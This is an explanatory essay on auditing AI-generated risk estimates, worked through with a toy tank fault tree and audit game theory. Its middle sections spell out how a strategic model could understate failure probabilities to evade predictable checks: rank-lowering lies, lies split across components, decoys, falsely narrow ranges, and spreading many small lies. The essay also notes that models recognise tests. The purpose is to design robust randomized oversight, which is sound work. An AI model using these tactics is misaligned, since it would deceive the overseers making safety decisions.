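Jackson and colleagues mention a stable order of importance as a possible quality measure for risk models that people can't test against real outcomes. They note that a stable order shows only that a model is internally consistent. If all the altered versions of a model use the same incomplete tree, they all leave out the same events.

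### Reserving effort for what the model omits

Once somebody suspects a specific omission, calculating the value of information can show whether it is worth checking. Suppose the engineers think there is a 10 percent chance that the cooling systems share the unreliable power supply. Finding out is worth 0.1 × (8 − 5) = 0.30 units. An exact check of the vessel would be worth 0.21 units, given its two possible values from the sensitivity analysis. If the two checks cost the same, checking the wiring is the better choice.

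Nobody can do this calculation for a hazard no one has thought of, so the plant has to set aside some time for a general search without knowing what the search is worth. Wisakanto and colleagues also recommend adding an ample buffer to the assessed risk for unforeseeable hazards. A buffer that doubled the tank's total to 0.006 would make the plant stop, with an extra loss of 2 units if the original estimate was right. The buffer's size is a matter of judgement, and a bigger one isn't always better because stopping also causes losses.

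### Unsolved problems in AI risk modelling

The remedies that rely on experience are hardest to use for catastrophic AI risks, because the catastrophes haven't happened. Jackson and colleagues drew on a workshop with 22 experts to list the main unsolved problems. The field has no agreed standard for testing a risk model without outcomes, no agreement on which type of model suits which risk, and no objective way to decide when a set of scenarios is large enough.

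Many current estimates cover only some of the possible scenarios, so they may be lower bounds on the risk. The researchers consider such estimates useful for comparing safety measures but less suitable for showing that a system is safe. If the tank's estimate of 0.003 is only a lower bound, it can't justify running the tank, because the true risk could be above 0.005. A lower bound of 0.006 would justify stopping it.

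The workshop's participants favoured building several models with different assumptions. If the models disagree, the differences show which assumptions matter most. Jackson and colleagues argue that models can be useful even if their totals differ widely, as long as they rank the possible safety measures in the same order. Agreement is weaker evidence if the same people or similar language models built all the models, because the models may share omissions. The researchers also say that an organisation should not audit a developer it provides services to, and they warn that using language models to help estimate the risks of AI is circular.

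When it is impossible to test a whole risk model, researchers can test parts of it. For example, they can have novice hackers attempt a task with and without an AI system, then compare the difference in results with the model's estimate for that step. This tests one component well, but it can't reveal a way of causing harm that the model never included.

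## How a model could exploit a checking rule it can predict

A dishonest estimator can work out which components people will check and put its false values in the others, whereas an honest estimator's mistakes don't depend on what people check. Dassiou makes this distinction in an economics discussion paper on auditing, where a client's fraud depends on the audit but its accounting mistakes don't. Cook's *Signalling Game Models of the Auditing Process* (1996) describes how auditing theorists moved for this reason from models in which only the auditor makes decisions to models in which the manager can also influence the outcome. Importance measures and value-of-information calculations still have only one decision maker, the checker.

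A strategic estimator tries to get people to accept a false total. Suppose the true probability that the tank's backup cooling fails (B) is 0.06, which makes the true total 0.007, above the decision threshold of 0.005. The estimator has the correct figures but aims to keep the plant running.

### Lies that lower their own ranking

If people check the two components with the highest Fussell-Vesely importance (FV), an estimator can avoid detection by understating B a lot rather than a little. Reporting B as 0.02 would lower the total to 0.003, but the two cooling systems would still rank first, so people would check B and find the error. Reporting B as 0.0005 would lower the total to 0.00105 and B's FV to 0.05, compared with 0.86 under the true values. Overfilling, the shut-off and the vessel would each have an FV of 0.48, so people would check two of those instead, and their values are correct.

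This lie doesn't work against Birnbaum importance, which doesn't depend on a component's own stated probability. B's Birnbaum importance stays at 0.10, second to the vessel's, so checking the top two components by that measure catches the lie. Risk achievement worth (RAW) would catch it too. The lie raises B's RAW from 14 to 96 because it makes the total smaller.

An estimator that can predict people will use Birnbaum importance can split the understatement between the two cooling systems. Suppose it reports A as 0.01 instead of 0.10, and B as 0.006 instead of 0.06. The total is 0.00106, almost the same as before. Each cooling system's Birnbaum importance is the other one's stated probability, so understating both lowers B's importance to 0.01 and A's to 0.006. The top two components are now the vessel and the shut-off, so people check those and miss both false values.

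Dividing the lie also makes each part easier to excuse. The single lie understated B by a factor of 120, while the divided one understates A and B by a factor of ten each. Even smaller understatements would work. If the estimator reports A as 0.04 and B as 0.012, which are too low by factors of 2.5 and 5, the total is 0.00148 and neither cooling system is in the top two by FV, Birnbaum importance or RAW. With three events in a cut set, understating each by a factor of about 4.6 would make the cut set look a hundred times less likely.

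If a model splits a lie between two estimates, correcting only one may not change the decision. If a checker corrects B from 0.006 to 0.06 but leaves A at 0.01, the total rises only to 0.0016. But the correction raises A's Birnbaum importance to 0.06, above the shut-off's, so a checker who recalculates the ranking and has a check left would look at A.

The estimator cannot hide a false estimate for the vessel this way. A rupture causes a release by itself, so the vessel's Birnbaum importance is 1 whatever the other values are.

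### Decoys

A strategic estimator can also overstate the risk of something harmless to draw checks away from the lie, as long as the stated total stays below 0.005.

Suppose the estimator reports B as 0.02 and the probability of overfilling (C) as 0.22 instead of 0.05. Two checks by FV would have caught the small lie about B on its own. With both changes, the total is 0.0047, and overfilling and the shut-off have the highest FV. The checker finds that overfilling is much less likely than stated and lowers the total to 0.003, although the true total is 0.007. The estimator appears to have been too cautious, which may make the checker trust the rest of the estimate more. A checker who recalculated the ranking would see the cooling systems return to the top, but would need a third check to find the lie about B.

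If checks are assigned by Birnbaum importance, overstating a component's value can send a check to its partner instead of to the component itself. If the estimator reports B as 0.0005 and C as 0.15, the shut-off's importance rises to 0.15, above B's 0.10. The two checks then go to the vessel and the shut-off, which have correct values, and nobody checks the false values for B and C.

| Report | A | B | C | Stated total | Highest by FV | Top two by Birnbaum |
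|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.00700 | A, B | E, B |
| One large lie | 0.10 | 0.0005 | 0.05 | 0.00105 | C, D, E | E, B |
| Divided lie | 0.01 | 0.006 | 0.05 | 0.00106 | C, D, E | E, D |
| Smaller divided lie | 0.04 | 0.012 | 0.05 | 0.00148 | C, D, E | E, D |
| Small lie with decoy | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.00470 | C, D | E, D |
| Large lie with decoy | 0.10 | 0.0005 | 0.15 | 0.00205 | C, D | E, D |

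Decoys can add less to the total risk and still draw checks if people choose by Birnbaum importance instead of FV. To outrank a lie by FV, a decoy's cut set has to contribute more to the total than the lie's cut set does, which pushes the total closer to the threshold. Birnbaum importance doesn't depend on an event's own probability. The estimator could add "a vehicle breaks the tank open" with a probability of 0.00001, and it would have an importance of 1, the same as the vessel. Ten such events would add only 0.0001 to the total but could use up ten checks. Fault trees built honestly also contain rare events like these, so their presence isn't evidence of dishonesty.

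### False certainty

An estimator can manipulate value-of-information calculations through the ranges it gives, without changing the fault tree. Suppose the evidence really leaves B equally likely to be 0.02 or 0.06. The average is 0.04 and the total is 0.005, so running the tank and stopping it both have an expected loss of 5 units. Learning B would be worth 1 unit, because half the time the plant would find that running has an expected loss of only 3.

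A strategic estimator could instead report the range from the sensitivity analysis, 0.01 or 0.03. The expected value of partial perfect information (EVPPI) for B is then zero, so a checker who follows the calculation does not check B.

The estimator can also widen a harmless range to create a decoy. For example, it might assign a 5 percent chance that the probability of overfilling is 0.43 and a 95 percent chance that it is 0.03. The average is still 0.05, so the total and all the importance measures stay the same, but checking overfilling now appears to be worth 0.09 units.

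Stated confidence can also sway people. Management-Issues' *Pulling the wool over the auditors' eyes* reports an experiment in which Joe and colleagues asked 67 senior auditors from major firms to audit an imaginary company. The company was either high-risk or low-risk, and its managers sounded either certain or hesitant. When the managers of a high-risk company sounded certain, the auditors relied more on their explanations, planned fewer tests and chose less reliable ones. Confidence had no such effect at low-risk companies. In this experiment, unsupported confidence weakened the planned testing most where careful testing was most needed, though a narrow numerical range might not influence an engineer in the same way.

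### Bowlin's audit games

Financial auditors have a similar problem with predictable checks. Under risk-based auditing, they spend more time on the accounts that are more likely to contain errors, and a manager who knows this can falsify an account that gets less attention. *Risk-Based Auditing, Strategic Prompts, and Auditor Sensitivity to the Strategic Risk* (Bowlin, 2011) tested whether people anticipate this.

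In the laboratory, some participants played auditors and others played managers in a simplified audit game. Some accounts had a higher risk of misstatement for reasons unrelated to any manager's choice, which Bowlin calls non-strategic risk. The auditors divided their resources among the accounts, and the managers could override an account, which means deliberately misstating it. Bowlin also varied the auditors' resources and asked some auditors to predict what the managers expected them to check and how the managers would respond.

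Without that prompt, the auditors concentrated on the accounts with high non-strategic risk and neglected the ones that looked safe. The managers exploited this by overriding the low-risk accounts more often than the high-risk ones. An account less likely to contain an honest mistake could therefore be more likely to contain a deliberate misstatement. The tank's backup cooling is in the same position when its false value of 0.0005 puts it at the bottom of the FV ranking.

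In Bowlin's dissertation, *Can strategic reasoning prompts improve auditors' sensitivity to fraud risk?*, the auditors who had to predict the managers' behaviour used more resources overall and put almost all of the increase into low-risk accounts. So the prompt mostly led them to add checks rather than move existing ones. A checker who has already committed the whole budget can only add a check by giving up another.

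Auditors with more resources used more of them, but the relative effect of the prompt held at every resource level, so thinking about what the other side expects still matters when the budget is bigger. For the tank, the prompt would mean asking which components the estimator expects people to skip, and whether a false value in one of them could change the decision. The games can't show how often managers or AI systems would lie in practice, because they gave players misreporting as an option.

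Rankings may contribute to the problem. In a later experiment, *Contrast Effects and Auditor Sensitivity to the Strategic Risk of Fraud*, auditors who saw accounts with different risks of ordinary error used that difference as a rule of thumb and paid little attention to the managers' incentives. When the accounts didn't differ, the auditors did respond to incentives, but in the wrong direction according to game theory. They worked harder when managers faced large penalties for misreporting, although large penalties should already discourage it. An importance ranking shows people this sort of difference between components, so it could distract them from the estimator's incentives.

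Kachelmeier, Majors and Williamson (2014), in *Does Intent Modify Risk-Based Auditing?*, found that people in an auditor's role matched their effort to the risk less closely when the risk came from somebody's intentional actions than when the same risk had an unintentional source. Auditors may therefore need help with more than spotting possible fraud. Simon (2008), in *The Effect of an Intentional Strategy and Forming Expectations on Auditors' Identification*, gives some reason for optimism, because auditors who identified more of the relevant fraud risks could then identify more procedures that target fraud.

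Managers also respond to what they believe about the auditor. The University of Alabama's *Auditors can prevent fraud just by tipping their hand* describes a study by Sealy and Simon that distinguishes several levels of auditor reasoning. Zero-order auditors follow standard procedures. First-order auditors consider how managers may manipulate the accounts, and second-order auditors also consider how managers will react to the audit plan. According to Utah State University's *New Study Finds Audit "Signals" Can Deter Fraud Before It Happens* (2025), managers saw fraud as less risky when auditors repeated last year's steps, and were less likely to commit it when they knew the auditors were thinking strategically. A reviewer who always checks the parts of a risk estimate in the same ranked order is similar to a zero-order auditor.

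### When a predictable rule can work

Economists have shown that some audit rules work well even when everybody knows them. In *Income tax compliance in a principal-agent framework*, Reinganum and Wilde (1985) compared random tax audits with a cut-off rule, under which the tax authority audits everyone who reports an income below a set level and nobody else.

Suppose people with incomes of $50,000 or more owe a tax of $10,000 and everyone else owes nothing. The tax authority announces that it will audit every report below $50,000. Someone who earns $80,000 can avoid the tax only by reporting less than $50,000, which guarantees an audit, so they gain nothing by lying. The authority doesn't need to audit the other reports, because nobody gains by exaggerating their income. Random audits would waste some effort on them. Reinganum and Wilde prove that random rules are never better than cut-off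 rules and are sometimes worse, and that cut-off rules are the cheapest way to get truthful reports when taxes and fines are fixed sums.

Under this rule, the only people who get audited are those with no reason to lie, so the audits bring in no extra money, as the Caltech magazine Engineering & Science (1986) points out. The authority still has to carry them out, because otherwise the threat of an audit would stop working. DiGregorio and Paradisi (2022) note that the case for announcing a threshold assumes that the authority can commit itself in advance and that taxpayers are risk-neutral. They describe their study as the first evidence on the effects of disclosing such a threshold, so the theory went a long time without much testing.

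The tax rule works because every profitable lie leads to an audit. Checking by FV has the opposite effect, because the more the estimator understates a component, the less likely people are to check it. The FV rule is therefore weak both because the estimator can predict it and because the estimator's own report decides which components people check.

An equivalent cut-off for the tank would require people to check all five components whenever the stated total is below 0.005. The estimator could not gain from a false total, but every estimate in favour of running the plant would take five checks, and an estimate with more components might take a hundred. After confirming many honest estimates, people would probably also be tempted to stop checking. The rule avoids the problem of choosing components only if the budget covers all of them.

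Lazear's *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (2006) examines when to tell people what an inspector will check. Suppose police can watch 10 miles of a 100-mile road and fine a driver £50 for each watched mile on which the driver speeds. If drivers don't know which miles the police are watching, the expected fine for speeding is £5 a mile. A driver who gains £2 a mile from speeding therefore obeys the limit everywhere, while one who gains £8 a mile speeds everywhere. If the police announced which miles they were watching, the second driver would slow down on those 10 miles.

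An earlier version of the paper, *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test* (2004), applies the same reasoning to school tests. Lazear concludes that predictable high-stakes tests are best when learning and monitoring are very difficult, because students who would otherwise learn almost nothing at least learn what is on the test. He also concludes that schools should not use these tests when learning and monitoring are both easy.

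This argument for announcing the checks is weaker for a risk estimate. A student who learns half the syllabus has still learned something useful, but an estimate with one false component out of five can lead to the wrong decision. Announced checks would help only if they covered every component the estimator could falsify to bring the total below the threshold. One alternative is to choose some checks at random. The US audit regulator announced in 2020 that it would select more of its inspections this way, according to the University of Kansas's *PCAOB risk-based inspection consequences evaluated using new model*.

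### What the argument assumes about the model

The false reports above require a capable estimator. It has to know or strongly suspect that the true total is above the threshold, and know which component is responsible. An estimator that sincerely believes the backup cooling fails 2 percent of the time is only mistaken. To get a lie past the checks, an estimator also needs a fairly good idea of which measure people use and how many checks they can make. The large lie about B passes if people choose two checks by FV but fails if they choose two by Birnbaum importance, and the divided lie (A at 0.01 and B at 0.006) fails if they choose four by Birnbaum importance.

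The assumption that the model knows the rule is probably the easiest of these to satisfy. The measures are in textbooks, and a plant might describe its procedure in the same document that asks for the estimate. Developers' reports from 2025 and 2026 also describe models recognising that they were being tested, so people can't assume that a model will treat a test and a real estimate the same way.

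The estimator also needs an incentive to mislead. It might have one even if it doesn't favor a release, for instance if its developers trained it on users' approval, so that it gains when people accept its estimates. But such training could just as easily produce a general tendency to say what users want to hear, regardless of which components they check.

Predictable checks can draw effort away from unchecked work even when nobody intends to deceive. Detzen, Gold and Wright gave 182 experienced auditors an audit to plan and varied how likely regulators were to inspect one of the accounts. The auditors planned more hours for an account with a high inspection risk and fewer for other accounts, even those with a high risk of misstatement. For trade receivables, the difference was about 7 hours although the risk of misstatement was the same, according to the American Accounting Association's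 summary of the study. If a model's training rewarded accuracy only on the components that people usually check, the model might similarly become less accurate on the rest.

Finally, if people ask for the same estimate ten times, a strategic estimator has to give similar false values each time, with supporting evidence. The divided lie is especially hard to maintain because it needs false values for both A and B. Suppose separate runs of the model supply A and B, and only the run that supplies A gives a false value. A is then 0.01 and B is 0.06, which gives A a Birnbaum importance of 0.06, second after the vessel's, so two checks catch the lie.

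### Why ordinary error is probably the larger problem today

The errors that researchers have found in AI estimates so far can be explained without assuming dishonesty. Cao and colleagues found overstated factors, and Lorenz and Fritz found ranges that were too narrow. Both look like ordinary mistakes, and nothing suggests that they depended on which parts the model predicted people would check.

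A ranking is still a good guide to errors like these, and giving it up can misdirect checks. If a plant switched from FV to Birnbaum importance only to guard against lies, it would check the vessel first, even though the same proportional error in either cooling system would matter more. Attention to dishonesty can also distract people from honest uncertainty. *Does emphasizing management bias decrease auditors' sensitivity* (2021) describes an experiment in which a one-sided emphasis on bias made participants less sensitive to imprecise measurements when managers had relatively weak incentives to bias their reports.

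A checker who looks at Birnbaum importance as well as FV would catch an estimate of 0.0006 for B that should be 0.06, whether the model understated it deliberately or misplaced the decimal point.

The balance between honest and deliberate errors also depends on what the existing checks catch. Running the tank at a true risk of 0.007 loses 2 units more than stopping, whether B's error is honest or deliberate. Suppose 10 percent of estimates contain an honest error of this size and 1 percent contain a deliberate one. If the checks catch nine-tenths of the honest errors and none of the deliberate ones, each kind remains in 1 percent of estimates and adds an average loss of 0.02 units per estimate. With better checks for honest errors, deliberate errors would then cause most of the remaining loss, even though they were initially ten times rarer.

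## Checking rules that hold up against a dishonest estimator

If the overseer (whoever sets the checking rule) chooses checks partly at random, the estimator can know the whole rule and still not know whether a particular lie will get through.

Game theorists call this kind of problem an inspection game. In the version that fits a risk estimate, the overseer first commits to a probability of checking each component. The estimator learns these probabilities, but not which components the overseer will check, and then chooses the lie that hides the most risk on average.

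For the tank, suppose a lie could hide 4 thousandths of yearly risk in either A or B, 1 thousandth in either C or D, and 2 thousandths in E. The total would rise by these amounts if the true probability of A, B, C or D were three times the one in the original table, or if that of E, the vessel, were five times the one listed. The plant can make two checks, and a check always exposes and corrects a lie.

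If people always check A and B, the estimator lies about E and gets 2 through every time. If people check each of the five components with probability 0.4, the estimator lies about A. That lie escapes 60 percent of the time, so it gets 2.4 through on average, which is worse than always checking A and B. If people instead check A and B with probability 0.75 each, check E with probability 0.5, and never check C or D, a lie about A escapes a quarter of the time, a lie about E escapes half the time, and a lie about C always escapes. Each of these lies gets 1 through on average, so the estimator can't do better than 1.

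To derive these probabilities, let g be the risk that a lie about a component could hide and p the probability of checking it. The lie lets through g(1 − p) on average. If v is the most that the overseer will let any lie get through, every component needs g(1 − p) ≤ v, and the cheapest way to achieve this is

p = 1 − v/g if g is greater than v, and p = 0 otherwise.

The probabilities have to add up to the number of checks, m. If k components have a g greater than v, then k − v(1/g₁ + … + 1/gₖ) = m, and so

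v = (k − m) / (1/g₁ + 1/g₂ + … + 1/gₖ).

To find k, the overseer adds components in order of g, largest first, until no component left out has a g above v. For the tank this gives A, B and E, and v = (3 − 2) / (1/4 + 1/4 + 1/2) = 1. Two checks can't bring v below 1, because that would require higher probabilities of checking A, B and E, and these already add up to 2. With one check v would be 2, with three 0.67, and with four 0.33.

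### Amounts that the estimator cannot influence

The rule fails if the amounts come from the estimator's own figures. Suppose the estimator uses the divided lie, reporting A as 0.01 and B as 0.006 when the true values are 0.10 and 0.06. This understates the total by almost 6 thousandths, but tripling either reported value would add only 0.12 thousandths. An overseer who calculated the amounts this way would check C and D with probability 0.6 each and E with probability 0.8, but would never check A or B.

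The overseer therefore needs upper limits from another source, such as failure records from other plants or an engineer's judgement written down before the estimate arrives. How much risk a lie about A can hide also depends on B, so the value of B used in that calculation must also come from an outside source.

Assuming the worst about every component is a poor substitute. If a lie could hide the certain failure of any component, the amounts for the original tank would be 18, 98, 9.5, 49.5 and 997. The rule would then check the vessel 97 percent of the time and never check A or C, although nobody seriously believes the vessel is certain to rupture.

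Rough limits are still useful. If the overseer sets an amount at half its true size, at most twice the planned risk gets through in that component.

An overseer who knows the decision can judge lies by the loss they cause instead of the amount of risk they hide. With a stated total of 0.003, hiding 4 thousandths makes the plant run when it should stop, a loss of 2 units, while hiding 2 thousandths causes no loss because the true total only reaches the threshold of 0.005. Always checking A and B would then prevent every harmful single lie. This advantage is fragile, though, because with a stated total of 0.0045, hiding just 1 thousandth would be harmful.

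### Announcing the rule but not the draw

Economists call this order of moves Stackelberg commitment. A leader fixes a strategy, and a follower who has seen it picks the best reply. *Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) applies the idea to a hospital that looks for employees who open patients' records without good reason. The hospital can audit only one of many record accesses, so it chooses the probability of auditing each one, along with a level of punishment. The employee then picks the violation with the best expected result for themselves. Harsh punishment also harms the hospital, because it makes employees fearful.

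The solution has the same pattern as the tank rule. When the hospital uses some punishment and doesn't put all its effort into one target, violations at the audited targets all leave the employee equally well off, and no violation at an unaudited target leaves the employee better off. Blocki and colleagues argue that a good audit rule, like a good encryption method, should still work when everybody knows it, since employees may work out the rule by watching.

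The overseer still has to turn the probabilities into a choice of which components to check. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2014) presents an algorithm for an auditor with several inspectors, which first finds each target's probability and then splits the result into complete assignments. For the tank, the overseer can toss two coins to check A and B half the time, A and E a quarter of the time, and B and E a quarter of the time. For a longer list, the overseer can lay the probabilities end to end along a line, pick a random point in the first unit of length, and check the components at that point and at every whole unit after it.

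The 2014 model also allows for inspectors who can check only some of the targets. If one engineer can check only the cooling systems and the other only the remaining components, A and B have to share one check. It is then best to check each with probability 0.5, and a lie about either lets 2 through instead of 1.

The draw of which components to check has to stay secret until the estimate and the evidence for every component are final. An engineer who asks for more evidence about B before then reveals that B will be checked. The overseer could save a dated copy of the estimate, then make the draw using a public lottery result from the following day. Neither side could have known that result in advance, and an outsider could confirm that the overseer didn't choose the components by hand.

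*A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) uses a simulation to show how much it matters to keep the choice of checks secret. A company reports a figure in 12 rounds, and an auditor checks some of them. One of the company's strategies is to report honestly in the rounds it knows the auditor will check and add 0.05 in all the others. When the auditor chose four rounds at random but disclosed them, the auditor never detected this strategy. When the auditor kept the choice private, the company could either add 0.05 in every round or guess which rounds would go unchecked. The auditor detected both strategies in all 30 runs, on average at rounds 1.3 and 2.1 respectively, counting from zero.

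The benchmark also contains a strategy that works even when the auditor checks every round. The company bases its report on 100 cases instead of 1,000, which widens the auditor's margin of error from 0.031 to 0.098, so an error of 0.05 falls within it. An estimator could similarly support a false value with so little evidence that no check could refute it. Requiring a minimum sample size exposed this strategy at the first audit, but it would also flag honest companies with few cases.

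Burnat and Davidson didn't assign payoffs to the company or the auditor, so their simulation compares particular strategies and doesn't find the company's best one. The detection results also provide little information about harm, because the simulated company doesn't change its behavior after the auditor catches it.

### Lies in several components

The tank rule assumes a single lie. An estimate with a hundred components gives the estimator another option, which is to spread many small lies across them. Suppose people check 10 of the 100 at random. One false component escapes with probability 90/100 = 0.90. With five, all of them have to be among the 90 that nobody checks, which has probability

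90/100 × 89/99 × 88/98 × 87/97 × 86/96 = 0.58.

If 20 components are false, the probability of missing all of them is 0.10. For a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false component, people would need 95 checks if one were false, 45 if five were, and 13 if 20 were.

Spreading the lie across more values is therefore riskier for the estimator, but only if finding one false value changes how people treat the rest. If people correct only the values they check, ten checks remove a tenth of the false values on average, however many are false.

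If all five of the tank's probabilities were 40 percent higher than stated, the total would be 0.0056, over the threshold, though no single error would stand out. Random checks can reveal the pattern. If honest errors were equally likely to be too high or too low, the chance that ten wrong values would all be too low would be 1 in 1,024. Such a result would be evidence of bias, though not necessarily of dishonesty. Because the checked components are a random sample, people can also use their average error to adjust the unchecked ones. They can't safely use the average error of the ten highest-ranked components this way, because those components may differ from the rest.

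Two lies in the same cut set can hide more than the sum of what each would hide alone. If C and D are both three times their stated values, the two lies together hide 4 thousandths, while the separate amounts add up to only 2. The rule that was best against single lies never checks either component, so this pair would always go undetected.

One remedy is to give every component a minimum chance of being checked. If C and D each get a 0.2 chance, the other components share the remaining 1.6 checks, and the formula gives A and B 0.65 each and E 0.3.

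Another option, common in financial auditing, is to sample in proportion to size. In monetary-unit sampling, every pound in the accounts has the same chance of selection, so an auditor is ten times as likely to check an invoice for £10,000 as one for £1,000. The tank's amounts add up to 12, so with two checks, a component with amount g has a 2g/12 chance of being checked.

| Rule | A | B | C | D | E | Worst single lie | Worst combination |
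|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A and B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Equal chances | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| Best against one lie | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 4 |
| In proportion to size | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 2.67 |
| Minimum chance of 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.4 | 2.4 |

The last two columns give the average risk that gets through, in thousandths. In the final column, the overseer rejects the whole estimate after finding one false value, and the last two rules use the line method with the components in alphabetical order. Lies about both cooling systems would hide 16 thousandths of risk, but every draw under these two rules includes at least one of the systems.

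Sampling in proportion to size is probably the best of these rules for ordinary use. It takes one line of arithmetic, gives a lie about any component some chance of being caught, and performs almost as well against a single lie as the rule designed to catch one. In accounting, it has the same weakness as checking by Fussell-Vesely importance, because an understated item is less likely to be sampled.

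### What a penalty adds

So far, the only consequence of a caught lie has been that people correct it. The estimator therefore gains on average from lying about any component that people don't check every time, so the checks limit the harm from lying but don't deter the estimator from doing it.

*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) studies audits with penalties. One of its examples is a US benefit that pays only people with less than $2,000 in countable assets. The agency can't verify every claim, so it commits to a probability of auditing each kind of report. In the model, applicants then choose the response that is best for them, and if several are equally good, they choose the one that is worst for the agency.

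Their formula for the audit probability, in the tank's terms, is

p = (g − v) / f,

where f is the penalty for a caught lie, including the loss of what the lie would have gained. If f equals g, this is the tank rule. If f is twice g, two checks reduce the estimator's best average gain from 1 to 0.33, as much as four checks would without the extra penalty. If f is 2.5 times g, checking every component with probability 0.4 removes the gain completely.

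These figures measure the estimator's gain rather than the plant's safety. An estimator that ignored the penalty and lied about A would still get 2.4 thousandths past the checks under the equal checking probabilities. An overseer who isn't sure a penalty works should choose probabilities that would be acceptable without it.

Das and colleagues prove that a higher penalty or a cheaper audit never leaves the auditor worse off, because the auditor can audit less and keep the same deterrent. They also show that an exactly optimal rule may not exist. In their example, people with low claims tell the truth if the auditor checks more than a quarter of the high claims and lie if it checks fewer. At exactly a quarter they are indifferent, and the auditor's worst-case result drops from almost 1.875 to 0.25. In practice, the auditor should check slightly more often than the calculated threshold.

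A budget can also be too small for any rule to work. With the payments and penalties in that example, an auditor who can check at most a quarter of the applicants can't rule out an outcome in which everybody claims the higher payment.

The auditor might also wait to see the overall pattern of reports before setting the probabilities. Das and colleagues find that this gives no advantage if larger claims don't carry disproportionately larger penalties. Their result doesn't cover an engineer who changes the plan after a check exposes an error, so it isn't a reason to avoid recalculating a ranking as findings arrive. Their model also has many separate applicants, whereas a single estimator can coordinate all its lies.

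### Unpredictability in auditing standards

Financial auditors already have to make some of their work unpredictable. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board's standard on fraud, *International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)* (2025), requires them to vary what they test, when and how much in ways the company can't predict. The revision applies to audits of periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026.

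The standard requires some tests whatever the auditor thinks of the risk, such as tests of journal entries, because managers can override a company's controls in unpredictable ways. These tests work like the minimum chance in the tank rule, since a low risk rating doesn't exempt an area from them, but the standard doesn't prescribe random draws or set any probabilities. The IAASB also warns that procedures that are good at finding errors may not find fraud.

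The standard also requires auditors to compare management's earlier estimates with what happened later, and this would be easy to copy. A plant could keep every risk estimate a model has produced and compare the components with later outcomes, even if the harmful event is too rare to test the totals.

### What inspections achieve in the field

Experiments with real inspections test parts of this theory. Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, studied more than 600 village road projects in Indonesia and compared each project's official costs with independent engineers' estimates. Raising the share of projects that the government audited from 4 to 100 percent reduced missing spending by 8 percentage points. According to the working-paper version, the villages heard in advance that audits would be more likely, and the savings more than covered the cost of the audits. Encouraging villagers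 to monitor the projects themselves had little effect on average.

This is good evidence that people respond to a credible announcement of checks, but the audits were certain to happen, so the experiment can't show how well a random draw works. The experiment is closest to checking all five of the tank's components.

A result from India is less favourable to random inspection. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with an environmental regulator to double the inspection rate at some industrial plants, assigning the extra inspections at random. Those plants complied only slightly more than before. When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, it inspected half of them less than once a year and those it expected to pollute most up to ten times. In simulations based on the experiment, the inspections the regulator chose reduced pollution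 three times as much as the same number of random ones, although the paper also found that the regulator had poor information about pollution.

The Indian result is a strong argument against giving every component an equal chance of being checked, which also does badly for the tank. It is a weaker argument against random checks that favour the components where a lie could hide the most risk. The regulator could also rely partly on its own knowledge of which plants were dirty, whereas someone checking an AI system's estimate may know little about the components beyond what the estimator has reported.

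Announcing a strategic approach deterred some fraud in the study by Sealy and Simon. But according to the University of Alabama's account, the managers who still committed fraud put more effort into hiding it, and auditors found it harder to detect. Suppose 10 percent of estimates contain a lie and checks catch 80 percent of those, leaving an undetected lie in 2 percent of estimates. If an announcement halved the number of lies but cut the detection rate to 60 percent, that share would still be 2 percent. The account doesn't include effect sizes, so it's unclear which effect is larger.

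### After a check exposes a lie

A model has no money, so the penalty for dishonesty has to be something other than a fine. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) lists three kinds of sanction for AI agents that collude. Developers can lower an agent's score or reward, take away some of its tools, or exclude it from the system temporarily or permanently. For a dishonest risk estimate, the most practical responses are rejecting the whole estimate, checking more of it, and retraining the model.

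The last column of the table assumes that the plant rejects the whole estimate when a check exposes one lie, so the other lies fail too. But the plant then has no estimate. If it asks the same model for another, the model can try again. A lie about A that escapes detection a quarter of the time has a 58 percent chance of getting through at least once in three attempts. The plant could instead stop until it has an independent estimate, but then a model whose goal is to stop the plant only has to include an obvious error.

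Honest errors are a bigger practical problem. If 5 percent of an honest estimate's components contain a mistake, ten checks will find at least one 40 percent of the time. A plant that rejected every estimate in which a check found a mistake would reject a lot of useful work. A sensible rule would set a tolerance in advance, for example by rejecting an estimate only when a correction changes the decision or when a value is wrong by more than a factor of three.

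Widening the checks is less drastic. When auditors find fraud, the IAASB standard requires them to reconsider the reliability of management's other statements and of the evidence they already have. They must also consider whether earlier audits are affected and, in exceptional cases, whether to withdraw. If an estimate had a hundred components, a plant could check ten at random, then check the rest if any of the ten were false. If 20 of the hundred were false, this would expose all of them 90 percent of the time. But if 5 percent of the components contained honest mistakes and a single mistake triggered the full check, the average number of checks would rise from 10 to 46. The plant also has to keep enough people available to do the extra checks, or the threat of them won't deter dishonesty.

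Both responses leave the model unchanged, and a penalty deters it only if its behaviour depends on the consequences. Retraining is meant to change the behaviour directly by giving the model a lower score for each lie that a check exposes. Idowu and colleagues describe a simulation in which pricing programs learned to keep prices high without agreeing to. A penalty for prices above the market average reduced the collusion, and a large one nearly eliminated it. That penalty applied automatically, but people checking a risk estimate see only the lies in the components they check.

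That difference creates the main danger of retraining. A model can avoid the penalty by telling the truth or by lying about components nobody checks, and both get the same training score. Under the rule that never checks C or D, lying about either would never lower the model's score. Giving every component a minimum chance of being checked is therefore even more important when the results are used for training.

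Idowu and colleagues raise three more problems that also apply here. It is hard to establish which part of an AI system caused the bad behaviour, or whether the behaviour was intentional. A developer can release a slightly changed model under a new name, so excluding a model may achieve little. Harsh sanctions can also make an agent too cautious. A model that learned to overstate every risk would avoid penalties for hiding danger, but the tank would stand idle at a cost of 5 units when the expected cost of running it was only 3.

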